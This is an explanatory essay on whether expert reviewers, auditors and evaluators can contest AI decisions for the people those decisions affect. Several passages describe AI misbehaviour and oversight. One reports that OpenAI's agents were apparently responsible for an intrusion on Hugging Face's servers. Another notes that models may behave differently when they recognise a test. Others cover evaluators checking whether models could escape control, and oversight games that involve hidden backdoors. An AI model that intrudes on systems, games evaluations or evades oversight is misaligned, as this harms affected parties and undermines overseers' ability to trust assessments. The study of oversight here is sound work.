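| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

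Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had few new secrets to reveal, whereas the acceleration team had seen data on training and computing power. The more access an evaluator has, the more reason the company has to keep the evaluator's reasoning unpublished. The embedded team's narrower redaction terms are therefore an improvement, but model architecture is among the excluded subjects. It will not be clear how narrow the other categories are until there is a dispute over an important passage.

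### Invited guests and bank inspectors

METR is funded by donations, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That funding makes it fairly easy for METR to refuse a company's money, but it still depends on the company for access. An evaluator that embarrasses its host may not be invited back, and without access it has much less to offer its donors. The free tokens also matter, because testing frontier models takes a lot of computing.

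Outside experts told Reuters that they worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Even if all the available evaluators are honest, a company can benefit by picking the one whose methods or interests suit it best.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The daily work is similar, since both kinds of inspector have desks in the building and talk to staff. But a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. Although national banks in the United States pay fees that fund the federal agency supervising them, the agency decides whom to send and what they examine.

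### What changed in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its auditor. The state required its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

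For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had technicians from engineering colleges repeat the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants carried on as before, but technicians checked a sample of their readings too, so the researchers could measure how inaccurate the ordinary audits were.

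Audits under the ordinary system were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. At least 52% of plants therefore exceeded the limit and still passed. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Plants could hire auditors who were willing to write a clean report, and honest auditors risked losing clients.

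Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who presumably had the most to fear from an accurate report.

Because the changes were made together, the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from repeat measurements or better pay. It is still strong evidence that the old system, in which the client chooses and pays the auditor and there is no second check, produces false results even for something as concrete as dust in a chimney.

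New York's hiring audits have the same weakness, since the employer chooses and pays the auditor. A law requiring audits, in California, Illinois or anywhere else, would not fix this. METR is funded by donations, so developers don't pay it to evaluate their frontier models, but they still choose their evaluator, as companies did in Gujarat before the trial. A regulator could draw evaluators by lot from a qualified list and fund them through a levy on developers, much as Raji and colleagues proposed for algorithm audits in general.

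The list would be short, because Anthropic and OpenAI have named only seven organisations between them, and one of them, Hugging Face, was still in talks with Anthropic in October. Some of the seven have very different skills, so a lottery might assign biosecurity specialists to a question about training runs. Repeat checks are probably easier to copy. A second team could redo a sample of the calculations, though nobody can remeasure the risk of a catastrophe the way a technician remeasures dust. If METR calculates 1.97 from a company's private figures, Apollo Research should be able to get the same answer from the same figures in an afternoon.

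### Whose complaint could reach them

These evaluators act for the public. They ask whether a model could escape its developer's control, help somebody build a weapon or accelerate its own development. Everybody shares these risks, whether or not they use the model. No individual could investigate them, so the evaluators don't replace challenges that people would otherwise have brought.

These evaluators offer almost nothing to a person who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose Anthropic made the language model that mistook the applicant's payments to her brother for loan instalments. METR's team inside the company is looking for dangers to society, not mistakes in individual loan decisions. The terms also exclude customer data, which presumably includes the bank statements the lender sent to the model. If she wrote to METR, its staff would have no right to open her file and no power to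 change the result.

The terms that Reuters and ITPro describe give members of the public no way to request an investigation. The companies decide when evaluators come in, and the two sides agree on what to examine. Anthropic's employees can raise concerns more easily, because the company encourages them to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. An employee who knows that the company is hiding a problem can tell the evaluators in person.

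California's 2025 law does require the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for anyone to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly, in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The lender's 30,000 refusals in a year would fall far short of this definition, even if every one were wrong.

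An outside victim helped start the best-known inquiry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). But Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion on its own servers and get the whole industry's attention, while a refused applicant may not know which company built the model that read her bank statements.

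## Can experts judge a system that outperforms them?

An expert who challenges an AI decision in place of the person affected has to recognise when the decision is wrong. This gets harder as AI systems improve, because when an expert who makes more mistakes than the system disagrees with it, the mistake will often be hers. How much this matters depends on whether she is checking the procedure, the result or the reasons.

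### Procedure, result and reasons

A reviewer checks the procedure by comparing what the lender did with what its rules require. She checks whether the lender used the approved version of the model, kept sex and ethnicity out of the inputs, notified the applicant, and had a person read the appeal. She needs the rules and the records for this, so she can do it even if she is far worse than the model at predicting defaults, and it gets no harder when the model improves.

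A reviewer who checks the result asks whether the applicant should have got the loan. She can work out the answer herself, in which case her own accuracy matters, or find a way to test the model's answer without doing so.

Checking the model's reasons usually takes the most skill, because the reviewer has to find out why the model refused a loan and then judge whether that was a good reason. A model might correctly refuse an applicant who could not afford the loan, but do so because of her postcode. A reviewer who checked only the result would miss that.

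Courts that oversee expert agencies have mostly settled for checking procedure. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how US law responded to increasingly technical agencies by requiring records, stated reasons and disclosure, so that judges could oversee work they could not redo. When judges review substance, they often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in an emissions case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

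Procedural checks can take a lot of time and work. Caputo gives the example of a recent change to one number in the US limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. A decision can also meet every procedural requirement and still be wrong. The lender could follow each step correctly and still refuse the applicant over a debt she had repaid.

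### When the reviewer and the model disagree

Suppose the lender's model is right in 98% of its 100,000 decisions, and a human reviewer who decides every case herself is right in 90%. A decision is right if it approves an applicant who qualifies under the lender's own policy or refuses one who doesn't, as a slow and complete investigation of the file would establish. Every decision is yes or no, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's.

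| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 88,200 | 1,800 |
| Reviewer wrong | 9,800 | 200 |

The reviewer and the model disagree in 11,600 cases, and the reviewer is right in 1,800 of them, about 15.5%. If the lender always adopts her answer, its wrong decisions rise from 2,000 to 10,000. If she always defers to the model, her review corrects none of the 2,000 mistakes.

To improve the results, a reviewer has to know which disagreements she is right about, not just how often she is right. A reviewer who knows she is right in about one disagreement in six might overrule the model that often. If she picks those cases at random, she overrules it about 1,800 times, corrects 280 mistakes and adds 1,520, so the lender ends up with about 3,240 wrong decisions.

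For a reviewer with accuracy *r* and a model with accuracy *m*, the share of disagreements in which the reviewer is right is *r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *r*)]. When the two are equally accurate, the share is one half. If the model improves to 99.5% accuracy and the reviewer stays at 90%, the share falls to 4.3%.

Applicants challenge refusals but almost never approvals. Suppose the model refuses 30,000 people and is wrong about 1,000 of them. A reviewer with 90% accuracy who reads all 30,000 files will overturn 900 wrong refusals and 2,900 correct ones, so fewer than one in four of her reversals would be right. The review might still be worth doing if a wrongful refusal were more than about three times as bad as a loan to someone who doesn't qualify, but the lender and its applicants would probably disagree about whether it is.

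### What can change the odds

The calculation assumes that the reviewer looks at the same file as the model and judges it less well. That assumption fails when an applicant sends in a receipt. Before the receipt arrives, the odds that the reviewer is right in a disagreement are 1,800 to 9,800. If such a receipt is 20 times as likely to turn up when the model is wrong as when it is right, the odds become 36,000 to 9,800, and the reviewer is right about 79% of the time. Any evidence that is more than about 5.4 times as likely when the model is wrong makes the reviewer more likely to be right than the model.

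If she can rerun the model on the corrected record, she only has to judge whether the receipt is genuine.

A reviewer is less likely to catch a model's errors if she tends to make the same ones. She may rely on the same outdated data from a supplier, or she may see the model's score before she forms an opinion and lean towards it.

| How the errors overlap | Disagreements | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|
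| Never wrong about the same file | 12,000 | 2,000 (16.7%) |
| Independent errors | 11,600 | 1,800 (15.5%) |
| Reviewer makes half of the model's mistakes | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) |
| Reviewer makes all of the model's mistakes | 8,000 | 0 |

Even if the expert's weaknesses are entirely different from the system's, this barely helps her, because the system makes only 2,000 mistakes for her to find and she makes 10,000 of her own. Shared weaknesses can remove the benefit completely.

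Her effect also depends on which cases reach her. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time improves on the model only where more than 10% of its decisions are wrong. If the model wrongly refused 60 of 300 applicants who appeal, she overturns 54 of those refusals and wrongly overturns 24 others, which leaves 30 mistakes instead of 60. Using her only for appeals could therefore be reasonable even if she would add errors by rereading every file, provided applicants with strong cases are the ones who appeal.

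The lender can learn when to let the expert overrule the model only if somebody later finds out which of them was right. It might find that 600 of their 11,600 disagreements involved a document the model never received, and that the expert was right in 500 of those but in only 1,300 of the other 11,000. If the lender then lets her overrule the model only when there is a new document, its mistakes fall from 2,000 to 1,600.

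### Experts working with stronger AI

The final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to a procedure in which software scored the scans first. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The procedure with software cut readings by 44% and caught a larger share of the women's cancers, about 81% compared with 74%.

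In this trial, the software directed the radiologists' attention to scans that were more likely to show cancer and left the judgment to them. Appeals could similarly direct a loan reviewer to files that are more likely to contain mistakes. The researchers could also measure what the radiologists had missed, because cancers that appeared between screenings were found later.

Experts may lose skill when they work with such software. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported on four centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and in 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so something else might explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, the reviewer's 90% in the calculation would fall over time, probably without her noticing.

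Doctors also don't automatically make better diagnoses when they can use a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let half use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The researchers had carefully written the instructions for the model when it worked alone, and the doctors got no training in using it. In a second trial the following year, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about as well as the model alone. Both trials used a model that is now very old, and a written case leaves out much of what a doctor learns from a patient.

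*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. This roughly matches the lender's calculation for reviewers who overrule the model without knowing when they are right. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many of the participants were not experts.

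In *Combining Human Expertise with AI* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists read scans with and without AI predictions and patients' clinical histories. The histories improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the AI predictions on average did not. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these errors, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the software rather than both.

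Some experts outperform the system. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. It estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it and that the other 10% did better. The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. As with loans, the researchers could see how a defendant behaved only if a judge had released him, so they needed statistical methods to estimate how the others would have behaved.

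A lender that wanted to keep only the reviewers who outperform the model would need thousands of past reviews with known outcomes to identify them. An ombudsman who hears forty loan complaints a year will never have that many.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by a model it has not released. Mathematicians then had to review work by a system that could solve problems they couldn't. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, whereas referees can spend months on a single difficult proof.

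Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first failure. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the errors in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

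These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because nobody had yet examined most of the others. The share of medical refusals that insurers reverse has the same limitation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is concerned about the more than half that no computer has checked, which is about 216 of the 372 results. By fully refereeing a random 50 of these, experts could estimate the share that are wrong to within about ten percentage points.

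Errors can spread because manuscripts in the release rely on one another. The model's answer to a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions is 62 pages long. Leech and colleagues point out that it depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. A referee who accepted those 62 pages would have checked only part of the argument.

Experts also had trouble reading the manuscripts. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other researchers better.

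An expert who can't follow an argument can't reliably tell a deep proof from a confidently stated mistake. The mathematicians OpenAI consulted as an advisory group called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anybody understood it yet, as 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports. Kim can benefit from the proof before he understands it, but a borrower who is refused a loan needs the reasons to know what to dispute.

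### Answers that are easier to check than to find

In mathematics, a reviewer's skill matters much less when a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The author breaks the argument into steps so small that a computer can verify each one, and the check doesn't depend on understanding why the argument works. About 42% of the October results came with a Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

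The largest test came on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much, but the next day the Lean community certified the proof. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what its members had checked:

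- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two separate tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

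Only the first item needed an expert in number theory, and she had a short definition to read. Alpöge admitted that he was publishing the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result is about as certain as any in mathematics, although nobody yet fully understands why it is true.

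A valid Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a deliberately false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The false proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. The chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof.

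Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code proves a weaker version that uses five. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

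The equivalent for a lender would be correctly telling an applicant that they don't qualify, but giving an explanation unrelated to how the model reached that decision. Checking the result could not catch the unrelated explanation.

Some questions about the lender's model have answers that are easy to check. An outsider with no lending expertise can rerun an application without the repaid debt and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. For some kinds of model, a computer can also prove a general property, such as "removing a debt never raises an applicant's estimated risk". But someone has to specify the property first, and experts in lending and fairness will disagree over which properties to require. Nobody can prove that a refused applicant would not have repaid.

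The checks also have to be open to people who might object. When OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain problems, it published the proof and a Lean version. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are coordinating the examination, two of whom proposed the hypothesis in 1999. For its claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists vetted it, so other experts couldn't catch errors the committee missed.

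### AI assistants for the reviewer

Reviewers could use AI to help them judge AI. In one method, called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that recognizing a flaw an opponent has pointed out is easier than finding the right answer alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges answered questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. A weaker language model acting as judge improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable evidence.

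Other results are less encouraging. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It clearly helped judges who lacked information that the debaters had, but the results were mixed when judges had the same information and were less capable than the debaters. An applicant's dispute with a lender involves both kinds of gap. Debate could help a reviewer who hasn't seen the bank statements, but it may do little for one who has seen them but predicts defaults less accurately than the model.

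*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer grows. It measures the gap in Elo points, the ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. At that gap, the overseer would succeed an estimated 52% of the time in a debate game but only about 10% of the time when trying to find a backdoor hidden in computer code. These games were between language models, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over to a loan tribunal.

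A simpler method is to have a model write a critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a model trained to criticise code written by another model. Reviewers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63% of the time, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and raised fewer false alarms, so in this study they helped by filtering its criticism.

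Public offices already use less ambitious tools. Since October 2025 the US patent office has run a pilot in which AI searches earlier publications before an examiner picks up an application, and sends the applicant up to ten of the most relevant. The examiner can check whether each document describes the invention, but can't see the ones the search missed. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), by Engstrom, Ho, Sharkey and Cuéllar, describes Insight, software that checks draft decisions on US Social Security disability appeals for about 30 kinds of problem. It can flag inconsistencies within a decision, but the judge still decides the claim. Both tools help with work where a person can confirm what the software finds.

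An assistant could do the same for loans. Suppose it reads all 30,000 refusals and flags 90% of the 1,000 wrong ones and 5% of the others. The reviewer then reads 2,350 files instead of 30,000, and 38% of them contain a mistake. With 90% accuracy, she would overturn 810 wrong refusals and 145 correct ones. That would leave 335 mistakes in the 30,000 cases, down from 1,000, even though she is less accurate than the lender's model. At 15 minutes per file, she would need about 590 hours instead of 7,500.

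The improvement depends on the assistant making different mistakes from the lender's model. If it learned from similar data and flags only 30% of the wrong refusals, she corrects 270, still wrongly overturns 145, and leaves 875 mistakes. The flagged files would look similar to the reviewer in both cases, so she might not realise that the assistant was missing most of the errors.

### What vouches for the assistant

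The ombudsman could test an assistant by inserting a false debt into 200 correct files and counting how many it flags. If it flags 180, it would probably catch between 85% and 94% of similar errors. But the test only covers the kinds of error that the ombudsman thought to plant, and an assistant that reliably spots false debts might overlook payments to a brother that the lender's model has mistaken for loan instalments. The result also applies to real files only if the assistant behaves the same way on them as on test files. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR (2026) thought this possibility might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

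Caputo proposes that courts should defer to a government agency's use of AI if the agency has audited it against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. A file on each system would record its purpose, tests and versions, and a major change to the model would require a new procedure. One evaluation could then support many decisions, which would take far less work than reviewing each one. A complaint office could treat its AI assistant the same way and stop relying on the test results when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

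This moves the problem to the auditor. If an AI system audits the assistant, someone has to vouch for that system too. In the Riemann case, the chain of checks ended with short definitions that experts could read and several separately written checkers that all had to agree. Some of those checkers had been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. For loans, the chain could end with things a person can verify directly, such as a creditor's confirmation of a payment date.

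Asking a second model for its opinion is a much weaker check. In ACS's article, the mathematician asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the company's high-profile results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. The reply could have been a useful warning, or a weaker system could have failed to understand a stronger one. The reader would have needed an expert to tell which.

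A reviewer should therefore use an assistant's output to find evidence. If the assistant flags a debt in the supplier's record that the creditor closed in April, she can phone the creditor. If it flags a refusal as possibly wrong without a reason she can check, she knows only that two systems disagree and, as in the 11,600 cases, cannot tell which side to take. The office could require its assistants to cite a document or a rerun for every flag, and measure how often the citations hold up.

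An assistant that the lender supplies would be a poor choice for an ombudsman, however good it is, because the lender could tune it to overlook the errors that cost most to fix. Using separate suppliers helps, but different companies may have trained their models on much the same data, so their mistakes can still overlap.

### Disputes with no answer to check

These calculations assume that each decision is right or wrong and that somebody could find out which. People can check whether a debt was repaid, and often whether the lender applied its own policy. In some other disputes, nobody can determine whether the decision was right, with or without AI.

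In credit, the dispute is often over the estimate itself, such as a 9% chance of default when the lender's limit is 8%. Repaying the loan wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, since about 91 out of 100 people with a true risk of 9% repay. An expert can check the estimate only for a group. If the lender gave loans to 300 randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise refuse at 9%, it should expect about 27 defaults, give or take ten. Twelve would be good evidence that the model overstates their risk, but it would not show whether this particular applicant was riskier than the rest.

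Such a trial costs the lender money and harms the people who receive loans they can't repay. Without it, a model can look 98% accurate even though nobody has tested its refusals, and the claim that it outperforms a loan officer may be weakest for the people who want to dispute a refusal.

Medical care has the opposite difficulty. A doctor usually finds out what happened to a patient, but not what would have happened under the other decision. If an insurer refuses a stay in a nursing facility and the patient recovers at home, she may not have needed the stay or she may have been lucky. Clinical trials give only the average effect for patients like her. The inspector general's reviewers avoided this problem by checking whether each refusal met Medicare's written rules. They could answer that, but it is not quite the same question as whether the treatment would have helped.

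Merit is even harder to judge, because people don't agree on what they are measuring. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted a little over a fifth of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so the experts did better than chance, but not by much.

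A model trained on past decisions might predict a committee's decisions better than any single reviewer could, but that would not show that it recognises good papers. Similarly, software that ranks job applicants by their resemblance to past hires may predict the company's choices without recognising good applicants. If an expert disagrees with the ranking, neither she nor the company can prove who is right, so the software's accuracy at predicting those choices gives her no reason to defer.

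Experts can still check the facts in these disputes, look for similar people whom the lender treated differently, and test whether a small change in an irrelevant detail alters the result. But they can't say whether 8% is the right limit, because that figure reflects how much risk the lender wants to take and how many reliable borrowers it is willing to turn away to avoid that risk. A regulator could ask the lender to defend that choice, but skill at predicting defaults would not settle whether it was fair.

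## What the affected person loses, and how procedures can restore it

Suppose an expert finds the repaid debt in an applicant's file, removes it, reruns the model and gets her the loan without contacting her. The decision is now correct, but she could still object that nobody listened to her or told her why the lender had refused, and that a stranger had read her bank records without asking.

Kaminski divides concerns about automated decisions into three kinds: instrumental concerns about bad consequences such as errors and bias, justificatory concerns about whether the system's reasoning is legitimate, and dignitary concerns about people's dignity and autonomy. She argues that no single form of regulation can address all three. Experts are well placed to find errors, and with enough access they can examine the reasoning. But they can do little for the affected person's autonomy if that person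 has no say in what they do.

### What a proxy can't supply

An expert needs the applicant to point out mistakes in her file, so the applicant has to know which facts the lender relied on. She also knows things that aren't in any file. As Vredenburgh (2022) points out in *The Right to Explanation*, people are often the best judges of their own interests and values. Suppose the lender offers her a choice between €3,000 now, instead of the €5,000 she asked for, and a full review in four months. An auditor might estimate that the review has a 70% chance of success. Whether she should take the €3,000 depends on whether she needs the money for a car to get to work next week or wants it for a new kitchen.

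She also loses the chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 welfare case, the US Supreme Court required a hearing suited to the person's capacities. According to the passages that Columbia University quotes, the government also had to disclose its evidence if the decision depended on findings of fact, so the person could answer it herself. A hearing can correct mistakes and also affects how people regard the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people's willingness to cooperate with an authority depends heavily on whether they think its procedure was fair.

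But a lender could listen politely to 300 applicants and never change a decision. Giving the listener the power to overrule the model can also make decisions worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The reviewer who was right in only 15.5% of her disagreements with the lender's model shows how this happens. The lender could avoid most of the problem by having a person listen, write down any new facts and order a rerun of the model. Half an hour with each of 300 applicants takes 150 hours a year. If an easier procedure raised the number to 3,000, one full-time employee could still hear them all.

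An audit report gives reasons, but they do not address the affected person's questions. An applicant who reads, for example, that about 3% of refusals were wrong does not learn whether hers was one of them or whether she should apply again.

Finally, the proxy decides whether to bring a case and when to stop. *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (Keller and Drake, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes how public interest groups choose cases. Litigation needs money and experts, so a group looks for a case that raises an issue of public importance and that it can probably win. A single refusal over an old debt may not meet either condition. If a group takes the case, the lender might offer the applicant her loan in return for dropping it. She would gladly accept, but the group would want a ruling that protects the other 29,999. Critics also complain that such groups appoint themselves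 to represent the public and often work with for-profit law firms. An expert could also continue a case that the applicant would rather drop, perhaps because her bank statements show payments she has not told her family about.

### What 21 people said they wanted

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes to tourists. They based the interview scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed to rank reports of illegal holiday rentals but had not put into use by January 2024.

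Each participant read a letter warning that the city had found their home to be an illegal rental and could fine them up to €21,750. They had six weeks to object by phone. They then received a page about the system, including the features that had raised their risk score, such as the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

Every participant first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of features did not explain this. One wanted to hear what they had done wrong and said, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined that they had never rented the home out, in which case they would have to prove that they hadn't.

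Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and would know about similar cases. One described this person as "Someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system." This role is close to that of an expert proxy, except that the affected person still takes part. Participants thought that challenges to the system itself would work better if people made them as a group. They also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

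The study is small and used an invented letter. All the participants had degrees, and a few admitted they wouldn't normally have read the information page. Yurrita and colleagues also caution against assuming that the results apply outside public enforcement. People who need a loan might care less about the procedure and more about getting the money quickly. Still, people with less education probably wouldn't want less help or find "street code +3.87" more useful.

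Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, gave 14 specialists in AI regulation a harder case. The specialists had to advise a fictional recipient flagged by France's family benefits agency, which scores 13 million households for fraud risk and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. They distinguished courts from other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones, but warned that neither explaining a decision nor contesting it works if the policy behind the system is flawed. Similarly, a refused borrower can get every error in her file corrected and still think the lender's 8% limit is too strict.

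### To whom does the lender owe an explanation?

Vredenburgh argues that individuals have a right to an explanation. In her account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's behaviour around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of these things because he never learns the charge against him.

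The right applies to institutions that people can't avoid and that have power over them. Vredenburgh includes private institutions if they distribute goods that matter for justice, and she thinks people have a strong interest in access to credit on fair terms where they need private property to carry out their plans. The lender probably qualifies, although an applicant who can easily borrow elsewhere has a weaker claim.

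If experts found and corrected every mistake, the applicant would not need an explanation to hold the lender to account, so a defender of expert proxies could question whether explanations protect people better than the alternatives. But she would still need one to plan, because an expert who corrects last month's decision can't decide for her whether to pay off a credit card before applying again. Explanation therefore seems hardest to replace where it concerns the future. This conclusion is narrower than Vredenburgh's, but a defender of expert proxies can't easily reject it.

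Her proposal would also have "free experts" (presumably at no cost to the person) explain the rules and what affects results across the whole population. For a model that combines 300 figures, an expert might say that paying off €1,000 of card debt usually lowers the estimated risk by one percentage point. If that is true for 90% of applicants but the risk rises for the other 10%, an applicant who relies on it could raise her estimated risk. She would do better to have the lender rerun her own application with the debt reduced.

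*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. The most obvious practical objection is cost, since writing individually to 30,000 refused applicants would take a great deal of staff time. This objection is weaker for automated decisions than for human ones, because software could do most of the work by testing single changes to each application to see which would change the outcome.

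Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the community instead. Some organisations use AI to govern, meaning that they set, apply and enforce an institution's rules. Lazar argues that this power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that the organisation uses it legitimately and has the authority to do so. They cannot do this if nobody can explain the system to them. For example, one official at a software company might change bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Even if each defendant received a good letter explaining their own decision, none would see that one person had changed the rules for all of them.

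One lender among fifty probably doesn't govern its applicants in this sense. A credit agency whose scores most lenders use comes much closer. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what Lazar's argument requires of a governing system. The organisation must show its rules, and also that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

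Experts can do much of that work, as long as they publish enough for others to judge it. Lazar calls Vredenburgh's argument complementary to his own, and the two arguments lead to different documents.

| | Explanation for the applicant | Explanation for the community |
|---|---|---|
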